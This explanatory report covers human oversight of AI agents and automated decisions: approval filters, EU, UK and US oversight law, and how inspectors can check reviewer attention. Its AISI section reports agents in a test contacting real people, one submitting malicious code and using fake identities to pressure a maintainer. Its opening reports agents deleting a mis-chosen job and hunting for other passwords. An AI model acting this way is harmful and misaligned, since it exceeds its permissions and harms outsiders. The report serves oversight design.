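**The agent's own request for help** can be the most informative reason to stop, because the agent can explain what it doesn't know. More than half of the developers in Wu's survey wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous. But an agent that hasn't detected its mistake won't ask. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Another agent failed to log in and began searching for other passwords instead of asking for permission.

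**An automatic filter** examines each action and decides whether to let it through. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, the filter blocked 937 of the planted dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers approved 800 of these and blocked only six that the filter let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

The testers caught six of the filter's 116 misses. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the filter's. So a person who checks behind a filter may add even less than their own catch rate suggests, because the two tend to miss the same things.

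Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. About 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The filter did less well on a small set of 52 dangerous actions from real work, letting through 17%. In those cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Someone who tells an agent to "clean up" some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a shared history. The filter wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

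### Moving a database overnight

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer database to a new system overnight, in 400 steps. The company could undo 394 of these steps, such as copying a table. The other six are irreversible: the agent deletes the old customer table, overwrites customers' ID numbers, erases the old backups, closes the account with the old supplier, emails every customer, and sends their records to an outside payment company.

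Suppose one of these six steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The table uses invented figures to compare asking about every step with the four ways of choosing when to ask.

| Method | Prompts | Chance the wrong step causes a prompt | Chance the engineer then catches it | Chance the engineer stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every step | 400 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
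| Fixed list that covers five of the six | 8 | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Engineer's choice | 20 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Agent's own request | 5 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Automatic filter | 12 | 90% | 60% | 54% |

The figures assume that the engineer reads less carefully as prompts increase, and that the agent's questions are clear but are rarely about the step that is wrong. If the engineer could stay alert through all 400 prompts, asking about every step would be the best method. It would beat the fixed list if the engineer caught more than half of the errors. But even at 30 seconds a prompt, answering them all would take three hours and 20 minutes in the middle of the night.

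Using the list and the filter together would raise the chance of a prompt to about 98% if their misses were independent, but the engineer would still stop the wrong step only 59% of the time. If the company instead kept the list and improved what the prompt shows, so that the engineer caught 80% of the errors, the engineer would stop the wrong step 67% of the time. For example, the prompt for deleting the old table could list the programs that still use it.

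If the agent reaches its first irreversible step at 2 am and the engineer wakes at 7 am, the job stops for five hours. The agent could instead do as many of the reversible steps as possible first and leave the irreversible ones for the morning. The engineer would then review the irreversible steps in one batch, along with the results of tests on the new database. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of review because it lets people judge related actions together.

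*When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers a method for spacing checks within a task. It balances the time a person spends checking against the time needed to find an error at the end, correct it and redo the work. This suits the 394 reversible steps but is less useful for the other six, because extra time cannot recover a deleted backup.

### The AISI test incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

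In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a project maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A list that treated "using the internet" as one critical step would probably not have helped, because AISI would have approved that step before the test began, and the approval would have covered contacting the maintainer as well as downloading a tool.

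A more specific list could have covered the attack by making the agent stop before creating an account, messaging anyone outside the test or proposing a change to somebody else's software. But probably nobody would have written one. AISI did not anticipate that agents would use their access against real people, and it hadn't been clear that earlier models needed to be told not to.

A list of permitted steps would have been safer than a list of dangerous ones. If the agents could have reached only named download sites, nobody would have needed to foresee the fake identities. However, such a list also blocks useful sites that its author forgot. Simon Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, which limits what agents can reach online. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests.

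The other ways of choosing when to stop might not have worked either. Nobody was watching the runs live, so no overseer could have stepped in. AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began. The agent also seems unlikely to have stopped to ask, since AISI is not certain when, or whether, it registered that it was dealing with real people. An automatic filter had a better chance, since AISI says that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

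A project maintainer stopped the most serious attempt, though AISI had never asked the maintainer to supervise the agent. The maintainer had advantages over a typical user who answers approval prompts. The code could not enter the project without approval, and the maintainer had nothing to gain from the agent finishing its task and presumably knew the software well. Even so, AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

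### Where the surgical comparison breaks down

When an agent has to stop and wait for a person, the operation moves at a pace that the person can follow. Otherwise, the agent can take dozens of steps while its overseer reads about a single one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past tests, containing almost four million messages. At 10 seconds a message, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them.

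A supervising surgeon can also take over from a resident, but the overseer of an agent often can't take over and may only be able to refuse an action. Yan's participants could stop their assistant from deleting a file, but people without software backgrounds could hardly finish a database move by hand. Refusing can also cause harm if it leaves half of the customers in the old system and half in the new one. When the overseer can only refuse, the designers have to build in a safe stopping point before the agent starts.

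The critical part of an operation is usually a recognisable stage, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look minor. Suppose a customer service agent may give credits of up to $50 without asking. If it misreads a policy and gives $20 to each of 3,000 customers, the company loses $60,000, though every credit was under the limit. No single step was critical enough to need a person watching, because the harm came from the total.

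*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their cumulative consequence. For the customer service agent, the screen might show that this $20 credit would bring the day's total to $5,000. The company also needs a limit on the total to determine when the screen appears.

### Alternatives to waiting for a person

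Making an action reversible often protects more than asking somebody to approve it. The company with the database could keep the old table for 30 days, store the new ID numbers beside the old ones, and postpone erasing the backups and closing the supplier account. It would then have a month to fix mistakes in four of the six irreversible steps. This requires some storage and an extra month's fee, and works only if somebody notices a mistake in that time.

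A delay gives people time to object. An agent could schedule customer emails for noon and let an engineer cancel them until then. If nobody looks, though, the emails go out, so a delay suits steps that could cause only moderate harm. If a step could ruin the company, the agent should wait until someone approves it.

Automatic limits don't depend on anyone's attention. A company can cap an agent's total spending, give it a login that can't delete anything, or let it reach only certain websites. Claude Code's filter is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them must switch modes or run the command personally. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is a sensible time to involve a person, because repeated blocks suggest that something has gone wrong with the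 task.

Limits are more reliable when they don't depend on software interpreting what an action means. Yan built a tool that used an AI model to sort other programs' functions into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the functions in the forbidden category. A login without permission to delete avoids this problem because it blocks deletion regardless of how a function is categorized.

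Some steps will still need a person. Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. In the database example, the agent still has to email every customer and send their records to the payment company. The engineer could review both steps in the morning, with a sample email, the number of recipients and a list of the data that would leave the company. If the engineer caught 80% of the errors in these two steps, and the company repaired any errors in the other four, the chance that the wrong step would do lasting harm would fall from 50% with the fixed list alone to about 7%.

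## What do AI laws require of the human overseer?

A company that uses an AI agent to move a database can usually decide when a person must check the work, but organisations that use AI to make decisions about people have less choice. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. UK law requires extra safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and more than a dozen US states restrict how health insurers use AI to decide what care to cover. These laws are fairly specific about what overseers must know and have the power to do, but they rarely set how much time each case should get or how many cases one person may handle.

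### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include many that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or form part of medical devices.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

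- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, as it was during the San Francisco power cut, so the provider has to work out in advance what stopping in a "safe state" would involve.

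The item about automation bias is probably the least useful, since teaching pilots about the bias didn't reduce it. A provider might help more by supplying examples of its system's mistakes for training overseers, as the EDPS recommends.

Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, but not who they are. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but they can organise their own staff and resources as they wish. Neither article limits how many decisions one person can check. If a bank gave one well-trained employee 1,000 loan decisions to check each day, a regulator who objected would have to argue that the employee lacked "the necessary support".

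The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person would confirm 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If they judge independently, both would confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also 81% rather than 90% of the true ones. The second check would therefore lead to far fewer wrongful stops but some additional missed matches.

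The benefit of involving two people depends on each reaching their own conclusion. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes between a second person who reviews the first one's decision and two people who decide at the same time without knowing each other's answers. The second arrangement prevents either person's answer from influencing the other's. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

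EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception could remove the check where the check would prevent the most harm.

### Postponed until at least December 2027

Neither article applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new dates are:

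- December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring
- August 2, 2028, for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 may never have to comply if it makes no significant changes to the design. But older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

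The same regulation weakened a broader duty on training. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems.

The reforms also removed machinery from the Act's direct application, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The European Commission can instead add safety requirements for AI under the EU's separate law on machinery. Article 14 therefore won't directly cover factory robots, even though a working stop button is especially important on a machine that can injure workers.

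### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves a system's decisions, rather than a formality. It calls oversight "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on results, much like the definition of a substantive requirement. But the EDPS doesn't offer them as an interpretation of the law, so a deployer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 without meeting either definition.

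The EDPS also lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight, and several of them call parts of the AI Act into question. One is that explanations of a system's output help people oversee it. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, a machine gave some of them wrong advice about which antidepressant to prescribe. When that advice came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. A provider that adds such explanations to help overseers interpret the output, as Article 14 requires, could make them worse at catching errors.

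Overseers also can't rely on a system to hand over control when it meets a case it can't handle. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the UK's National Health Service offered to patients. The checker failed to detect serious conditions, including heart attacks. An overseer who stepped in only when the system flagged a case as uncertain would have missed them.

The assumption that overseers will have the right intentions is the hardest for a law to address. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.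 An overseer can therefore have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires and still accept discriminatory recommendations.

The EDPS also holds that a decision can still count as automated when a person supervises it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect, but they often followed the tool. The EDPS wants organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

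### When is a person meaningfully involved?

Similarly, UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

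The law usually doesn't require a person to take part in the original decision, though it is stricter about sensitive data such as health records. An employer can either involve a person in every case or automate the decision and apply the safeguards. The safeguards concentrate human effort on cases where somebody complains, which may be efficient. But they help only after the decision has been made, and they help only people who realise it might be wrong.

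Under the draft guidance, a meaningfully involved person must:

- review the decision before it takes effect
- consider the data behind it
- understand the system's logic and limits
- have the authority to change the outcome.

The person has to do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks are still solely automated. Helping to design the system doesn't count either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

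The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the human involvement is meaningful.

Employers often fall short of this standard without realising it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores. But managers facing many applications focused on high-scoring candidates and rejected the rest with little or no review. In one case study, a manager trained to review everyone looked closely at "green" candidates and only glanced at "red" ones. That manager was meaningfully involved in acceptances but not in rejections, although wrongly rejecting applicants harms them more than wrongly accepting them.

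Unlike a simple demand for a reviewer, the UK test doesn't let an employer avoid the safeguards by hiring somebody to click "reject", because a token reviewer doesn't change the legal status of the decision. But this works only if the regulator finds out that the review is a token one. Until someone investigates, an employer can call its process "decision support" and save the cost of the safeguards.

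The ICO published the draft guidance for consultation in March 2026 and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### Doctors and insurance refusals

US state laws on health insurance are narrower and more concrete. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed clinician who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

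The insurer generally has to decide on planned care within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. The law sets no minimum time. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,200 refusals a day and four doctors review them. Each doctor has 300 cases in an eight-hour day, or 96 seconds per case. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, the insurer needs 25 doctors. The deadlines give an understaffed insurer a reason to review faster, though it could also meet them by approving more requests.

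When an insurer refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This small requirement is probably valuable, because a clinician who may have to explain the refusal to the treating doctor has a reason to read the file.

Other states use different wording, which could change what the reviewer has to do. Nebraska's 2025 law prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for refusing care. An insurer might comply by having a clinician agree with the software after a brief look. Arizona requires the medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement, according to the American Medical Association. That comes closer to requiring attention, but an inspector can't observe independent judgement directly. Texas goes further and prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system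 to make an adverse decision even "partly". Read strictly, this might prohibit a clinician from following the software's recommendation.

Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Most of these laws require a person to make or review decisions against the patient. It makes sense to concentrate human effort there, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

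Maryland also monitors results. Since June 2026, insurers have had to report their adverse decisions every quarter, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. The figures help the commissioner decide where to look without relying on reviewers' signatures, though an increase doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

These laws face a federal challenge from President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which is intended to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*.

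### What the rules fix and leave open

The table compares the three most detailed sets of rules.

| Element | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK test, under the ICO's draft guidance | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Timing | While the system is in use | Before each decision takes effect | When the insurer decides on medical necessity |
| Response time | Not fixed | Not fixed | Usually five business days at most for planned care, 72 hours if urgent |
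| Ratio | No limit on caseload; two people for remote biometric matches | No limit on caseload | No limit on caseload |
| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Licence and relevant clinical competence |
| Information | The system's abilities, limits and output | The data and factors behind the decision | Doctor's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances |
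| Authority | Override or stop the system | Change the decision | Make the decision |
| Proof | System logs, kept for at least six months | Record of the person's involvement | Written reasons, with a named clinician for the doctor to call |

None of the three laws requires the overseer to be in a particular place. This is reasonable because a person can review a loan or an insurance claim equally well from any desk, whereas a supervising surgeon may need to be present to take over by hand.

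All three rules give the overseer the power to change the outcome, so the term they improve most in the formula for net harm prevented is the chance that an overseer who notices an error can correct it. They do less to improve the chance that the overseer notices the error. They require information and competence, but an overseer with too many cases may not have time to use either. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, recommends a "manageable caseload" but doesn't suggest a number.

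How much harm an overseer can prevent depends on when they act. The UK guidance is the strongest on timing because a review counts only if it happens before the decision takes effect. California's law also covers reviews of care the patient has already received. A refusal at that stage can no longer prevent treatment, but it may leave someone with a bill. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee systems while they run, but it sets no limit on how long an overseer may take to respond.

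The rules also differ in whether they reduce the number of dangerous errors the system makes. California requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically and revise the software. Article 14 treats oversight as a defence against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which should discourage providers from relying on people to catch faults the providers could have fixed. The UK test concerns the person's involvement rather than the quality of the system.

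Harm from mistaken human interventions gets the least attention. An exception is the ICO's audit guidance, under which organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, and have a way to reverse the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer". Without such a log, an organisation can't tell whether its overseers make the system's decisions better or worse.

### Open standards or fixed numbers?

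Lawmakers have a good reason not to set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. The AI Act covers systems as different as exam graders and medical devices, and almost any figure would be wrong for most of them. Five minutes might be generous for checking a face match but far too short for a disputed asylum claim. A minimum time also doesn't guarantee that reviewers pay attention. A legal maximum can even lower standards, since an employer that had limited its reviewers to 80 cases a day might raise that limit if the law allowed 200.

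When a law leaves its terms undefined, the organisations it regulates often define them to suit themselves, as some hospitals did with "immediately available". California's 30-second limit for robotaxi companies' emergency lines may be somewhat arbitrary, but the companies can't redefine it.

Open-ended legal requirements also depend on someone else to supply the details, and in the EU this helped delay the protections. The EU expected technical standards to explain how providers could comply with the AI Act. Those standards were late, which the EU gives as one of the reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

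A better approach might be to require each deployer to set its own numbers before using a system. A bank, for example, would have to state how many loan decisions one person may check in a day, how long each check should take, and what evidence it has that people still catch errors at that pace. The numbers would fit the work, and an inspector could compare them with what the bank actually does.

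Deployers would choose lenient limits, so a regulator would need the power to reject them. Publishing the limits would also help. The EDPS describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that would require organisations to justify their use of automated systems and share the results of tests of their human oversight.

### Rules for AI agents in 2026

Governments have begun to write rules for AI agents, but so far these deal more with when an agent needs a person's permission than with how much attention that person pays. In May 2026, three Chinese government agencies issued joint opinions on agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as high-level groundwork. According to Geopolitechs, the opinions propose dividing an agent's actions into those that must stay under direct human control, those that a person may authorise,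 and those that the agent may take by itself. This is a sensible way to decide when an agent should stop and wait. How well it works will depend on which actions regulators put in each group and on whether people read the requests they authorise.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act for comment in 2026. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* reports that the draft would require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator and let users clearly grant or revoke its permission to act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the draft also provides for standards that make an agent's actions auditable. These measures would make it easier to tell who is responsible for an agent and to stop it after someone notices a problem, but identifying the operator would not ensure that the operator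 is watching while the agent works.

Two state bills from 2026 would require human involvement in certain decisions. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, would make a human the final arbiter of consequential employment decisions, including those that involve AI agents, according to Forkast. The Hawaii Senate's *Relating to the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) would require health care providers that use AI in consequential decisions about patients to have a qualified person review its outputs and either validate or override them. Hawaii's wording is closer to a duty to pay attention, because it covers the review as well as the final approval.

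The EU's AI Act will also cover some agents, because it classifies many systems by their use. From December 2027, an employer that uses a newly introduced agent to screen job applicants will need an overseer who can understand, override and stop it. But Article 14 doesn't specify whether the agent must wait for approval before rejecting anyone, or may reject 500 people before the overseer stops it.

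## How can an inspector tell attention from a signature?

Most laws on AI oversight call for an organisation to keep some record that a person was involved. The easiest record to produce is an attestation, a signed statement by the overseer that they were present or reviewed the work. Surgeons have long signed such statements for Medicare, but the statements have proved poor evidence of where the surgeon was. A click on "approve" is probably worse evidence of attention. An inspector can learn much more by planting errors for the overseer to find, or by having someone independent redo a random sample of the work.

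### Surgeons' signatures

Medicare accepts a surgeon's own note as evidence that the surgeon was present during the critical portions of an operation. In 2016, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told Senate Finance Committee staff that it had never studied whether surgeons followed its rules on overlapping surgery. Federal auditors had checked teaching hospitals' bills in the 1990s, but the largest recent cases began with whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knows of false bills to the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

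Jonathan D'Cunha, a former surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), brought one such case against James Luketich, the longtime chair of its department of heart and chest surgery. After a two-year investigation, the government filed its own complaint in 2021. It alleged that Luketich regularly performed as many as three complex operations at once, missed some critical portions, and kept patients under anaesthesia hours longer than necessary. It also alleged that the hospital's leaders knew about these practices.

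Luketich, UPMC and its physicians' group agreed in February 2023 to pay $8.5 million without admitting liability, according to the Justice Department statement in the IRS's *James L. Luketich, M.D., University of Pittsburgh Medical Center* (2023). Quarles & Brady's *UPMC Surgeon to Pay $8.5 Million to End Simultaneous Surgeries Suit* reports that UPMC blamed unclear regulations. The settlement lets UPMC ask CMS for guidance.

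The settlement also required a year-long outside audit of Luketich's Medicare bills. UPMC refused further oversight by the health department's inspector general, who reserved the right to exclude it from federal health programmes, according to HHS-OIG's *University of Pittsburgh Medical Center; University of Pittsburgh Physicians; and James Luketich*. An audit of bills can find operations that the surgeon's records don't support, but if the records are false, the auditor needs other evidence to check them against.

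A larger case in Houston included allegations of false records. In June 2024, a hospital, a medical school and a surgeons' practice agreed to pay $15 million to settle claims over heart operations by three surgeons between 2013 and 2020. The surgeons allegedly ran two operating rooms at once, sometimes started a second or third operation without naming a backup, and missed the "timeout" in which the team pauses to identify risks. At times they allegedly hid this by attesting that they had been present for the "entire" operation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, says in *Texas medical center institutions agree to pay $15M record settlement* that these are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

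The whistleblower in Houston received about $3.1 million, a strong incentive to come forward, but the complaint came six years after the alleged conduct began. Whistleblowing also depends on a colleague who can see that the overseer is missing. A nurse can see that the surgeon has left, but a person who approves an AI system's decisions alone at a screen may have no witness.

An inspector could have tested the alleged Houston attestations without a whistleblower, because nobody can be present for all of two overlapping operations. A computer could search a hospital's records for every surgeon who had attested to being present for the "entire" length of two overlapping operations. The search wouldn't work on a surgeon who attested only to the critical portions, since the surgeon decides when those begin and end.

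### A record of each absence

Entry and exit times are harder to falsify than a general statement of presence, because other records can contradict them. In January 2016, the Massachusetts medical board voted 5–1 to make surgeons document each time they entered or left the operating room. Fierce Healthcare's *Massachusetts hospitals must now document when surgeons enter, leave OR* reports that the proposed rules also required surgeons to name a backup for their absences and still needed approval from other state agencies.

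The final version of the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *243 CMR 2.00* took effect in August 2019. If the attending surgeon is absent for any part of an operation, the rule requires the patient's record to show the time of each absence and who was the attending physician meanwhile. The surgeon must also tell the patient beforehand which residents and other assistants will take part. According to Boston Magazine's *This New Rule Will Hold Massachusetts Surgeons More Accountable*, the Massachusetts Medical Society objected that teams at teaching hospitals can change too quickly for surgeons to identify everyone.

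In the earlier example of two hip replacements, the surgeon was needed in both rooms from 9:40 to 9:55. If the surgeon signed that he or she was "present for the critical portions" of both, an inspector would have two notes that looked in order. The Massachusetts rule would require patient A's record to show that the surgeon left at 9:40 and who took over. The inspector could then check whether that person was operating elsewhere at the time.

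The rule still has two gaps. It doesn't require the record to show when the critical portion began and ended, so an inspector may not be able to tell whether a 15-minute absence mattered. It also makes the surgeon responsible for the entry, although someone else may write it. A nurse's notes of the times as they happen, or a badge reader on the door, would be more reliable than a surgeon's memory at the end of the day.

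Even a perfect door log proves only that the surgeon was in the room. That is usually enough when the surgeon is operating, but a similar log would be very weak evidence that someone watching a machine was paying attention.

### Seconds per decision

Software can easily record how long a reviewer has a case open. For example, doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents obtained by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

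At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna's system, PXDX, checks whether a test or treatment is on a list of those the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees told ProPublica that when there was no match, doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 refusals.

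Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews took place after patients had received care. In its answer to a class action by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

No court has decided whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge let some of the patients' claims proceed because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The judge also found that three of the six named patients had not had their claims refused through PxDx (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).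 Cigna had testified that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter, and none of the three had one. In August 2026, the two sides proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action (the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

A very short review time is much stronger evidence that a reviewer wasn't paying attention than a long one is that they were. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who takes five minutes may have spent four of them on something else. If an inspector required a minimum time, an employer could disable the "refuse" button until that time had passed.

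Average review times can also mislead. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of 90 cases and 10 minutes on each of 10 others averages about a minute per case. The inspector should therefore look at the spread of times and compare it with how long a competent person needs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking the length of the queue.

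An inspector should also find out whether the employer rewards speed. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. It also assigned a "handle time" to each kind of task in its doctors' other reviews. Cigna called this the average time its doctors took, but a former medical director and others said it was the most they were supposed to spend, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

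### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate may mean that the machine is usually right or that the reviewer is approving its decisions without reading them. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions. That is a good rule if the operator has handled enough cases. But if the machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions and the operator has checked 500, there is a 61% chance that the machine made no errors for the operator to override.

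A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. A reviewer who is expected to override 5% of decisions can pick 5% at random, which meets the target but makes the system worse when those decisions were correct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases as well as counting corrections.

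An inspector can tell more if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Suppose a reviewer's initial judgement differs from the machine's in 8% of cases, but the reviewer overrides it in only 1%. The reviewer is thinking about the cases but usually gives way. An inspector could check the 7% where the reviewer gave way to see which judgement was right. An initial judgement is harder to fake than a final approval, though a reviewer in a hurry could enter the most likely answer every time.

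### Planted errors

By planting a known number of errors, an inspector can tell whether a reviewer overrides few decisions because the machine is reliable or because the reviewer isn't paying attention. In this invented example, two reviewers each check 1,000 real decisions and override nine of them. The inspector has secretly mixed 50 wrong decisions into each reviewer's set.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
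|---|---|---|
| Overrides among 1,000 real decisions | 9 | 9 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated real errors | 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10 | 9 ÷ 0.10 = 90 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 1 | 81 |

Two reviewers can have the same override rate even if one reads carefully and has a machine that makes few errors, while the other has a machine that makes many and misses most of them.

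The estimates of real errors assume that every override was correct and that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones. They are also rough, because the second reviewer caught only five of the 50 planted errors. That reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, so the machine could have made from about 40 to 270 errors. But even 22% is far below the first reviewer's 90%.

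The inspector also needs to plant some correct decisions that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 planted errors but do a great deal of harm by rejecting correct decisions too.

Choosing the errors is the hardest part, because a company that tests its own reviewers has a reason to choose easy ones. Faults that cause an obvious crash would make almost anyone look attentive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that people overseeing a programming agent missed faults with no visible effect because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An inspector should include such faults in the test.

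If a reviewer misses a planted error and a fresh, alert expert also misses it on the same screen, the company should probably change the screen rather than replace the reviewer.

Planting errors in an AI agent's work also requires the software to intercept a planted command before it runs, in case the reviewer approves it.

### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors in real work for years. Weapons and bombs rarely appear in luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded image of a threat into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too much, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

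The planted images also make threats less rare, which should improve detection. The test may therefore overstate how well the same screeners would do without them, though this matters little if the planting never stops.

A bigger problem is that screeners can sometimes recognise a planted image. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample, 24% of the images had visible artifacts, such as a threat that didn't blend properly into the bag. A screener who learns to spot these could score well on the test and still miss a real gun.

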